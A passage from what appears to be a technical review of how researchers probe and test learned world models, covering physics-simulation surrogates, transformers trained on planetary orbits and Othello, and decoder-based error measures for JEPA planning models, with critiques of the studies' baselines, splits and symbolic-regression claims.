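On the turbulent layer, models with higher forecast error also had higher probe error. The correlation between the probe's output and the true energy was 0.83 for the ConvNeXt U-Net and between 0.61 and 0.71 for the others. On the supergiant, the ConvNeXt U-Net again had the lowest error on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91, but the classic U-Net had the worst forecast and the second-best probe. On the third dataset, a supernova explosion, all four models had forecast errors of 0.30 to 0.40, and no probe's output had a correlation with the true energy above about 0.2. The probe error was about 140 per cent, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of 100 per cent.

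So forecast error and probe error largely rise and fall together, as the researchers expected, but there are sizable exceptions. FNO's forecast of the turbulent layer was worse than any model's forecast of the supernova, yet its probe had a correlation of 0.61. The supergiant ranking is also uncertain. The forecast errors on the turbulent layer are close to those Ohana and colleagues obtained with the same four architectures, but on the supergiant their best forecaster was FNO, with an error of 0.027, and their worst was the ConvNeXt U-Net, with 0.080. The two groups trained their models differently, which may explain the reversal. If Ohana and colleagues' ranking were correct, the worst forecaster of the supergiant would have had the best probe.

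Differences in probing may explain some of the gap between U-Nets and Fourier models. The probed layers have different functions. Internò and colleagues also used a ridge penalty of 1 throughout, the same fixed setting that distorted Kutluozen and colleagues' comparison of image models.

#### Whether the test conditions were new

The study describes its test sets as nine unseen cooling rates for the turbulent layer, three phases of the supergiant's evolution and 27 new environments for the supernova. It split the 90 turbulent-layer simulations into 72 for training the model, 9 for fitting the probe and 9 for testing, and the 29 supergiant simulations into 23, 3 and 3. These numbers match The Well's standard split, which randomly divides the simulations in each file 80/10/10.

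A random split doesn't reserve particular cooling rates for testing. If Internò and colleagues used the standard random split, as their reference to The Well's setup suggests, the test simulations were new runs but did not necessarily cover new conditions. The split would still prevent leakage between neighbouring frames, but the test would not count as out-of-distribution. With three supergiant simulations, it would be a small test in any case.

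### A pressure field that already gives the answer

For the turbulent layer, Internò and colleagues define internal energy by the ideal gas law, so the energy per unit volume is 1.5 times the pressure. Pressure is one of the model's four input fields. Summing it over the grid and multiplying by 1.5 therefore gives the present energy, which makes the readout linear and possible without any model.

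The study's control on the raw fields had an error of 58.5 per cent on the turbulent layer and 88.2 per cent on the supergiant. The researchers take the nearly fivefold improvement on the supergiant as proof of high-level abstraction in the model. But the control used a different kind of readout, which flattened all the fields into one list and fitted a separate weight to every entry. At the appendix's resolution of 128 × 128, four fields give 65,536 weights, to be fitted to about 900 frames from nine simulations of about 100 steps each. For the supergiant, the control had 1.3 million weights and about 300 frames.

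The probe on the model used the same small set of weights at every location. A readout of this kind on the raw fields of the turbulent layer would have four weights and a constant. Setting the weight on pressure to 1.5 and everything else to 0 would give the present energy exactly. The flattened regression could also represent this solution, but it had far too little data to find it, so its failure is not evidence about what the model added.

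For the supergiant, the target is density times the specific energy u (energy per unit of mass). If the same gas law holds there, u is 1.5 times pressure divided by density, so the density cancels and the target is again 1.5 times the pressure. The appendix makes this case look harder because u is not among the inputs and the probe must derive it from pressure and density.

#### The missing persistence baseline

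Summing the present pressure also gives a persistence forecast, which assumes that the next energy will equal the present one. The study does not report this baseline, but the probe on the trained model almost certainly did worse. If the energy halved steadily over 100 steps, the persistence forecast would be off by about 0.7 per cent at each step. The best probe's error on the turbulent layer was 36.9 per cent. For the persistence forecast to be that far off, a steadily decaying energy would have to shrink by a factor of more than ten trillion over the run.

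The forecast errors need the same baseline. An error of 0.02 on the supergiant may mean that the model learned convection well, or that the simulated star changes little between snapshots.

#### What the formulas describe

On the turbulent layer, symbolic regression found that the probe's output was about 1.48 times the pressure, within 2 per cent of the true coefficient of 1.5. Internò and colleagues present this as recovery of the gas law. But the search had the true pressure as an input and heavily penalized formulas whose units didn't match. The only simple expressions in its variables with units of energy per volume were pressure and density times velocity squared, so the search was likely to return a formula proportional to pressure for any probe that tracked energy at all.

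The formula also leaves out most of the errors of the probe it came from. Given the true pressure, 1.48P would miss the present energy by about 1.3 per cent, while the probe missed by 36.9 per cent. When the formula predicts energy well in new simulations, that accuracy comes from the true pressure, since the network is no longer used.

For the supergiant, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v the radial velocity. Internò and colleagues describe the second term as a correction for the kinetic energy of convection and confirm that its units are right. But internal energy doesn't include the energy of bulk motion, so the formula for a perfect probe would have no such term. The probe may have captured something closer to total energy, or used the motion as a proxy for heat. For the supernova, the program returned 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), which matches no known law, and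 the researchers reasonably treat it as a failure.

### The other readouts, and the supernova

The study compared its probe with several more adaptable ones. The table gives their percentage errors.

| Readout | Turbulent layer | Supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyIP's linear probe | 36.9 | 18.2 | 140.4 |
| A separate linear probe for each time step | 22.1 | 15.4 | 93.2 |
| Multilayer network on frozen latents | 37.2 | 19.1 | 125.5 |
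| Fine-tuning the last layer | 32.5 | 23.4 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 |

Internò and colleagues included the separate probes to measure how much error curvature causes, since a probe that changes with time can follow a changing response. On the turbulent layer, the separate probes cut the error from 36.9 to 22.1 per cent even though the target is linear in the pressure and has no curvature, so the improvement must have another cause. One possibility is the elapsed-time shortcut, because a probe fitted to a single time step can learn the average energy at that step.

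For the first two simulations, the table offers little sign that fine-tuning damages what the model knows. Fine-tuning the last layer gave a lower error than PhyIP on the turbulent layer, and the whole-model figures are only a few points worse. (The researchers' stronger evidence of damage comes from a model of planetary orbits.)

For the supernova, by contrast, fine-tuning the whole model cut the error from about 140 per cent to 18.3 per cent, with a spread of 18.5 points, and raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned network learned the task from the labels, so its low error is not evidence of what the original model had learned. That is plausible, particularly as the network also receives the pressure, density and temperature, from which the energy can be calculated. Fine-tuning a copy with random initial weights would have tested this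 conclusion, since a similar error would mean that pretraining had contributed nothing. Their claim that the method hallucinated competence goes too far, because the fine-tuned network did estimate the energy of simulations it had not seen, although unreliably, with a spread as large as the average error.

The reason the linear probe failed is less clear. The appendix describes the supernova dataset as a collapsing star with nuclear burning, whose energy comes from a lookup table, but Ohana and colleagues describe it as blast waves spreading through the gas between stars. The equations printed for the supernova include one for radiation transport, which better fits The Well's account of the supergiant, so the two datasets' descriptions may have been mixed up. If the target really came from a nuclear lookup table, either high curvature or poor forecasting could explain the failure under the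 bound.

### A readable direction that changes nothing

Neither parameter estimation nor PhyIP tests whether a model uses the quantity that the readout finds. Modgil tested this in 21 networks that generate a frame of the flow from a latent, some the present frame and others a future one. He found a direction in the latent that predicted the flow's spectral shape, meaning how its energy divides between large and small swirls, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Pushing the latent along that direction barely changed the network's output. An untrained encoder also had such a direction, with a correlation of 0.96.

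A likely reason is that the latent holds the same information in several places and the decoder uses another copy. Modgil built a network in which a small code and a larger main pathway both feed the decoder, and blurred the main pathway's copy of the spectral shape. In three of five newly trained networks with the blurred copy, the small code had a direction that changed the shape of the decoded flow and little else. None of the three networks with an unblurred copy had such a direction. The result missed the passing threshold of four in five that he had set in advance.

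## Fine-tuning as a test, and the dispute over planetary orbits

Modgil's fluid models show that a probe can find a quantity that a network makes little use of. Fine-tuning instead tests how a model uses its knowledge when it has to learn something new. The tester trains all the model's weights further on a few examples of a new task, then examines its answers for cases it hasn't seen.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues proposed this test for foundation models, which are trained on one broad task and then adapted to others. They reported that a transformer that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly does not rely on Newtonian mechanics when it learns a new task. Internò and colleagues, whose PhyIP protocol reads frozen latents, repeated the orbit experiment and blamed the failure on the fine-tuning.

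### The inductive bias probe

Many functions fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. If a model has learned how a system's state works, Vafa and colleagues argue, it should tend towards functions of that state. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose a supposed world model, which assigns a state to every input.
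2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and record its predictions for the same held-out inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same predictions, and inputs with different states get different ones.

The test doesn't score accuracy, because a small dataset leaves several acceptable answers for the held-out inputs.

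When there are finitely many states, each dataset gives every state a label of 0 or 1 by coin toss. Two measures then summarise the predictions, one for respecting state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing state (D-IB):

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Suppose a counter starts on square 1 of a row and moves left or right. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, while "right, left" ends on square 1. The table gives two learners' predictions for these three sequences, in that order, under every possible labelling. One learner bases its predictions on the final square. The other bases them on the last move, giving sequences that end in "left" the label of square 1 and the rest the label of square 2.

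| Labels of squares 1 and 2 | Goes by the square | Goes by the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first learner always treats the two sequences that end on square 2 alike, so its R-IB is 1. The second does so in two cases out of four, so its R-IB is 0.5. Their D-IB scores are 0.5 and 0.25. Even a perfect learner can't average more than 0.5 on D-IB, because two different squares get the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

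Neither measure means much alone. A learner that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB, and one that answered at random would separate different states as often as a perfect learner does.

### Lattice and Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to a row of up to five squares, which they call a lattice, and to Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move, then fine-tuned each on 100 datasets of 100 examples. For Othello, they used different orderings of the same ten opening moves, so that a network couldn't distinguish boards just by which squares were occupied.

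The table compares networks that started from random weights with networks already trained on moves. The LSTM is an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2 is a newer alternative to the transformer. The lattice has five squares.

| Network and starting weights | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
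| LSTM, random | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, random | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Every trained network's top prediction was always legal on the lattice and was legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. But training the transformer to predict Othello moves did not make it more likely to treat identical boards alike, and made it less likely to distinguish different boards.

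The trained networks seem to group boards by their legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. This is compatible with the finding that linear probes can read nearly every square from Othello-GPT, because a network may store the whole board while the legal moves are so prominent in its latents that fine-tuning on 100 examples picks them up first.

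Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on larger tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs. The transformer trained on Othello moves reached 95.6 per cent on this task, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. The Othello training clearly helped, although neither measure of inductive bias had improved.

The paper reports that models with better inductive bias scores do better on such tasks, citing correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three tasks. But recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same values with a minus sign, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. This result depends heavily on one untrained recurrent network that gave almost random answers. Its D-IB of 0.99 pushed its ratio to about 23,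 while no other network's exceeded 5. R-IB alone had a positive correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy at naming the majority colour. The claim that the probe predicts useful transfer therefore has weak support.

### A transformer trained on orbits

States such as position and velocity vary continuously, so two inputs seldom have exactly the same one. For these cases, the probe measures how well the prediction for one input forecasts the prediction for another:

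I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E[loss(h(m(xᵢ)), m(xⱼ))]

Here m is a fine-tuned copy of the model, the average is over the made-up datasets, and h is a simple function that converts one prediction into the other. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and the loss is squared error, so I is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions.

The test compares the model with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state and fits the same datasets. If the oracle produces similar outputs for two inputs, a model that has learned the state should do so too. Plotting the difference between the model's outputs against the difference between the oracle's for each pair of inputs would then give points along a 45-degree line.

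Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The transformer received positions at weekly or six-monthly intervals. Each coordinate was a token for one of 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

The transformer's forecasts were extremely accurate. One step ahead, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a persistence baseline, which copies the previous position. After 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller. The forecasts' R² was above 0.9999, but that alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the reported errors imply an R² of about 0.998 for the baseline.

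For the inductive bias probe, the made-up outputs were linear functions of a six-number state consisting of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer's predictions did not follow the oracle's, and were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

The transformer could not work out one of those numbers, the planet's mass, from the positions, because a light planet's path does not depend on its own mass. The oracle received the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem in an appendix, where they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave it two labelled points from each test trajectory. The plotted points still lay well away from the 45-degree line.

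### Force vectors and force laws

The second orbit test used a quantity that Newtonian mechanics defines. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the observations. Its forces at the other points were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces of the two nearest labelled states did well, so 1 per cent was enough for a learner that had the state.

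They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. They repeated the regression on five random samples of test points, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

None of the laws recovered from the transformer's predictions resembled Newton's, but the same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

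That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The appendix describes five samples of predictions from one fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function. The regression produced five formulas for that function, so it found no stable short description of it. The first formula above supports this interpretation. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it never exceeds 0.001, so cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) is 0.540 for every planet and the regression had in effect fitted a constant. The transformer still failed to learn the inverse-square law from these examples, but the formulas reveal little about what it learned instead.

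### Why Vafa and colleagues distrust ordinary probes

Vafa and colleagues give several reasons for preferring fine-tuning a model over probing its frozen representations. A simple probe may recover many descriptions of the state from the same latent without revealing which one the model relies on. Researchers also disagree about how complex a probe should be. Finally, what a network stores may not predict how it behaves on new tasks, which are what people use foundation models for.

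They also object that an ordinary probe depends on how the tester codes the state. In Othello, for example, a linear probe does much better with "mine" and "yours" than with black and white. R-IB and D-IB avoid this problem because they depend only on whether two states are equal. The orbit version still depends on the coding, because its outputs are linear in masses, positions and velocities. Describing the same orbits by the size and shape of their ellipses would produce different datasets.

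### The frozen probe's result

Internò and colleagues pretrained a transformer of the same size on orbits, then fitted a linear probe to its frozen latents to predict the force vector. They used 50 test sets, which they describe as out-of-distribution, to compare the probe with other readouts and with fine-tuning.

| Method | Weights changed in the transformer | Average error | Correlation with true force |
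|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on raw inputs | Transformer not used | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | None | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Nonlinear probe | None | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The correlation from full fine-tuning varied widely, with a spread of 0.35 around its average. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's correlation was about −0.9, so the forces it predicted pointed roughly the wrong way. The linear probe did much better on most of the solar system's planets but was less accurate for Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and Uranus, with an error of about 70 per cent.

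A nonlinear probe on frozen latents changes none of the model's weights, and in the table it scored about the same as the linear probe, with slightly lower error and correlation. This contradicts Internò and colleagues, who count nonlinear probes among the "invasive" methods that overwrite a model's representation. The usual objection to such probes, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address, is that they may learn the task themselves and so make the score misleading without damaging the model.

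The table also has no row for an untrained transformer, which would probably do badly because its random token vectors carry no information about which positions are close together. If so, the frozen probe's score is good evidence that pretraining made something related to force readable.

### How fine-tuning can damage a feature

Fine-tuning usually attaches a new readout with random or zero weights. The readout's early errors change both the readout and the features beneath it, even if those features were already right. Internò and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work by Kumar and colleagues.

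Suppose pretraining produced a latent f = a + b, the total mass of two bodies, and the new task is to predict that total. In every fine-tuning example, b happens to be 0. If the latent is frozen, the readout learns a weight of 1 on f and is correct for any b.

Now let the latent change as well:

prediction = w(ua + vb)

u and v start at 1, and the readout weight w starts at 0. Because b is always 0, training never changes v. Gradient descent with small steps keeps u² − w² at its starting value of 1 and stops when wu = 1, at u ≈ 1.27 and w ≈ 0.79. The model then fits every training example exactly, but it counts the second body's mass at 79 per cent of its true value.

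Internò and colleagues found signs of such changes in the transformer's deeper layers, where the weights changed by about 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in the early layers. They also compared the latents before and after fine-tuning using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of latents differ only in rotation and overall scale. The score stayed near 1 in the early layers and fell below 0.2 in the altered deep layers.

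Internò and colleagues then looked at the 20% of neurons whose weights had changed most. The best single neuron's correlation with speed and with distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while its correlation with mass did not. They call this erasure, but a drop of that size doesn't necessarily mean the information is gone, and it may also have moved to other neurons. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned latents would measure the loss more directly.

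They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has a mass of 1, whereas pretraining had covered a range of masses. Vafa and colleagues had also scaled the force vectors so that the strongest in each orbit had length 1, which probably contributed. Most planets' orbits are nearly circular, so the scaled force stays close to 1 throughout. For the Earth, the weakest force is about 94 per cent of the strongest. A model trained on such data mainly has to find the direction of the Sun, so the training does little to preserve information about distance.

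### Differences between the two experiments

The replication changed more than whether the weights were frozen. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for adaptation, five times the 0.0002 that worked best for Vafa and colleagues, and larger steps can do more damage to the pretrained weights. They also list 10,000 sequences for fitting the frozen probe. If full fine-tuning used only the narrow solar-system data, some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 comes from the difference in training examples rather than the method.

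The linear probe also had an advantage in the choice of layer. Internò and colleagues chose the tenth of the network's twelve blocks because the probe scored best there on the same 50 test sets they used for the final comparison, which tends to raise the reported score. Fine-tuning the last layer used the end of the network, so its lower score may be partly because information is harder to decode there.

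Narrow data can't explain the nonsensical force laws either, because those came from the separate experiment with 9,000 systems, whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The formula that Internò and colleagues present for full fine-tuning is identical, including the constants, to one of the five that Vafa and colleagues published.

The formulas from the frozen probe are not much closer to Newton's law. Internò and colleagues list three, in order of complexity:

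F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16)

F ≈ sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

The first describes a force that grows with distance, from about 0.46 at one astronomical unit to 0.79 at ten. The second also grows over that range. Only the third contains an inverse-square term, which falls to 0.001 at ten astronomical units. The third also contains a sine whose argument the paper omits. None of the printed terms includes either mass. Internò and colleagues say they recovered the inverse-square law with high fidelity, citing the correlation of 0.91. But a probe that reliably predicted the direction towards the star could have a high correlation even if it got the dependence on distance wrong, because a force vector has a direction as well as a size.

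### What the model stores and how it extrapolates

Despite these problems, both main results can be true, because the frozen probe tests what the transformer stores, while full fine-tuning tests how it extrapolates after training on a new task. A middle layer may hold much information about force, and gradient descent may still fit a few examples without using it.

Internò and colleagues regard the damage from fine-tuning as a measurement error. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function, so for their question the damage is part of what they set out to measure. Someone who plans to fine-tune the transformer needs to know that it extrapolates badly, whether it never had the knowledge or lost it during fine-tuning. But the result then applies to the model and the fine-tuning procedure together, and a different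 learning rate could change it.

The same definition covers a frozen transformer with a new linear readout. Testers could therefore run the inductive bias probe on that combination, though neither paper reports doing so. They would fit a readout to each of the 100 small datasets and compare its predictions with the oracle's. If the predictions followed the oracle's, the state would be both stored and easy to learn from, and the original failure would come from updating the weights. If they did not, a high probe score on thousands of sequences would be of little help to someone with 100 examples.

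Results from Othello bear on whether damage from fine-tuning is the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500, and the transformer's R-IB went from 0.78 to 0.71 and its D-IB from 0.59 to 0.63. Both scores were therefore already well short of perfect after ten steps, when the weights had little time to change.

They also tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without changing any weights. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. Fine-tuning can't have caused these failures. However, the models had not trained on the simulated orbits, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test used only five orbits.

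The latest version of Vafa and colleagues' paper, from December 2025, predates Internò and colleagues' preprint of February 2026 and contains no reply to it.

### Training choices that favour force or ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer failed to learn Newtonian mechanics and look for the cause in its training. They start with the tokens, because the transformer initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated and has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

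In the released weights of the original transformer, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues call a poor spatial map a deal breaker, since the force depends on distance. That judgment is too strong, because they probed the token vectors at the network's input. Later layers can refine a rough map, and the transformer's accurate forecasts suggest that they do.

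In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error depended on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors then build up during a rollout and can send the predicted planet into the sun. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

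The remaining choice was how many past positions the model could see. Newtonian motion needs only two. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + Δt² a(r_t)

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A model that sees only two positions has to compute that last term, or something equivalent, to forecast accurately.

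Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes throughout such models and reported the best layer for each quantity:

| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. With 100 positions, the model can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. They describe a phase transition between the two, although their appendix shows a gradual change as the number of visible positions grows.

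The two models also differ less than their names suggest. Every star in this dataset has the same mass, so a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse, and its position alone determines its gravitational acceleration. Both models therefore hold information about the same state in different forms, and even the quantity that is harder to decode has an R² of about 0.9. For comparison, the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found in their tokenised transformer corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83.

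Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that computes forces would generalize better to orbits unlike those in its training data. They used linear probes and did not fine-tune their models on new tasks, so their results don't show whether the Newtonian model would pass the inductive bias probe. The Keplerian model did better on ordinary forecasts because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Choosing between the two by forecast error would therefore favor the Keplerian model, even though force is harder to decode from it.

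## Decoding the state a model predicts

The orbit transformers predict positions, so a tester can compare their forecasts directly with where the planets went. A JEPA predicts a latent, which the tester has to decode before making that comparison. The measured error then includes both the predictor's mistakes and the decoder's.

### Subtracting the decoder's error

Cheung and He separate the two with their frozen decoder, D, which they fit only on real frames. They subtract its error on the latent of the real next frame, z_{t+1}, from its error on the predictor's output, ẑ_{t+1}:

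E_repr = error of D(z_{t+1})

E_pred = error of D(ẑ_{t+1})

E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

The score is each quantity's squared error divided by its variance, averaged over the quantities in the state, so always guessing each quantity's mean would score about 1. The decoder is a two-layer network trained without any test episodes.

A perfect predictor would give the decoder the same latent as the encoder does, so the excess would be 0 however poor the decoder was. But an excess of 0 doesn't prove the predictor is good. If the encoder had collapsed to a single vector, the predictor could output that vector every time and add no error. E_repr would then be about 1, so testers need to report it alongside the excess.

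The table gives the results for LeWorldModel's released weights on three tasks: pushing a block (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

| Task | E_repr | E_pred | E_excess | Excess as a share of E_pred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 | 22% |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 | 99.7% |
| Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 | 0.3% |

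### Why the Cube test has little power

The predictor adds about 0.0007 on both PushT and Cube, but the Cube figure is much less informative. Let e be the decoder's error on the real next latent, and let d be the change in its output when the predicted latent replaces the real one. Then

E_excess = mean of (e + d)² − mean of e² = mean of d² + 2 × mean of ed

If d is unrelated to e, the last term is zero and the excess measures the size of the change. On Cube, the excess would then correspond to a typical change of 0.027 standard deviations, compared with a typical decoder error of 0.49. Because the decoder error is so large, even a slight correlation between d and e matters. A correlation of −0.05 would completely hide a change of 0.05 standard deviations, whose square is more than three times the reported excess.

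Cheung and He saw this problem when they trained the model for five more epochs. The excess on Cube fell by 90 per cent (95 per cent interval, 70 to 110), while E_pred fell by only 0.3 per cent. A fall of more than 100 per cent would make the excess negative, meaning that the decoder did better on the prediction than on the real frame. Depending on which measure they used, a tester would conclude either that the extra training had nearly perfected the predictor or that it had changed almost nothing.

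Scoring each quantity separately might restore some of the test's power. Cube's state has nine numbers, and a decoder that recovered seven of them perfectly and two not at all would have an average error of about 0.22, close to the 0.244 here. Hu and colleagues' linear probe on the same task recovered the cube's position well but did not recover part of the gripper's rotation, so the error may well be concentrated in a few quantities.

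Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, had the same difficulty with a different kind of model, an encoder for still images. They compared ALPS with five other frozen encoders by training a predictor on each one's latents. They fitted a readout of the state on real frames only, then applied it to latents predicted five steps ahead. On Wall, a task in which an agent moves around a barrier, the readout's error in the agent's position was 9.76 units on ALPS's latents of the real future frame and 9.69 units on the predicted latents. Repeating the last observed latent gave an error of 10.71 units, so even a perfect prediction would have reduced the error by only about one unit.

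The latents probably did contain the agent's position, because a planner that compared latents from the same encoders brought the agent within 4.5 units of its goal in 88 to 92 per cent of trials. The readout may therefore have generalised badly to new episodes.

### Wrong actions and simple forecasts

A small excess could also mean that little happens in one step. To check that the predictor responds to actions, Cheung and He gave it the action from a different step. This multiplied E_pred by 29.1 on PushT, 15.7 on TwoRoom and 2.1 on Cube, and they conclude that the Cube predictor is the least sensitive to actions.

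The ratios are misleading because nearly all of the baseline error on Cube comes from the decoder. In absolute terms, the wrong action added about 0.09 to the error on PushT, 0.15 on TwoRoom and 0.27 on Cube. By that measure, Cube's predictor was the most sensitive to the action.

The comparison with simple forecasts has a similar problem, because the predictor's error includes decoder error, while the baselines use the true state and contain none. Against the constant-velocity baseline, the predictor's skill was 0.94 on PushT, 0.91 on TwoRoom and −0.74 on Cube, and Cheung and He describe the Cube predictor as degenerate. The persistence baseline's error on Cube works out at about 0.15. If that baseline had also gone through the decoder, and the decoder's error were unrelated to the baseline's own, its total error would have been about 0.39 and the predictor's skill against it about +0.4.

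Liu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by also applying their readout to the last observed latent, so the persistence baseline includes the readout's error. On PushT, where the workspace is 512 units wide, that baseline missed the block's position by about 38 units. Latents predicted five steps ahead gave errors of 5.6 to 12.0 units, and latents of the real future frame gave 2.7 to 3.5. The large gap between the baseline and real-frame errors made the test sensitive, and all six predictors had clearly learned something about how the block moves.

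### Better predictions and planning success

Cheung and He then asked whether a model with a lower prediction error is better for planning. They continued training the released PushT weights, saved a copy after each epoch, and had a planner use each copy to try to reach 50 goals. The table shows averages over three training runs. Latent drift is the distance between the predicted latent and the real one, so it doesn't depend on the decoder. The last column covers episodes in which the block started in a part of the workspace with little training data.

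| Extra epochs | E_pred | Latent drift | Planning success | Success where data were sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 1.123 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 0.839 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 0.814 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 0.787 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 0.774 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 0.768 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first extra epoch improved both prediction and planning. After that, E_pred and the drift kept falling in every run, but planning success stayed about the same. Success where data were sparse also levelled off below 90 per cent, so the plateau was not just a ceiling effect.

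Across the fifteen copies from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between E_pred and planning success was −0.010. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Even if the fifteen points were independent, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 would be compatible with that figure, and successive copies from one run aren't independent. The copies also covered only a 15 per cent range of E_pred, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation on 50 goals can't detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 points. Including the original weights changes the correlation to −0.88, but only because of the first epoch's gain.

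E_pred measures the encoder as well as the predictor. On PushT, E_pred fell by 0.0013 over the five epochs, while the excess fell by about 0.0005. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the encoder, whose latents became easier to decode. The latent drift gives some independent support, since it also kept falling while planning success stayed flat.

Comparing tasks also suggests that a larger cut in E_pred need not bring a larger gain in planning success. On TwoRoom, five more epochs cut E_pred by 93 per cent, but planning success changed by −0.7 points, with an interval of −4.2 to +3.1. On PushT, a 40 per cent cut came with a gain of 4.9 points. The reason may be that better prediction doesn't correct misordered latent distances of the kind Singh found on TwoRoom, but Cheung and He did not test any explanation.

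One-step prediction may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a planner has to predict several steps ahead. In 200 PushT clips, Liu and colleagues decoded the block's position five steps after the last observed frame. When each model predicted one step from the true preceding frames, the error was 3.2 units for the encoder DINOv3 and 3.6 for ALPS. When each model had to use its own earlier predictions, the error rose to 9.1 for DINOv3 but only 6.6 for ALPS.

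#### A control for extra training

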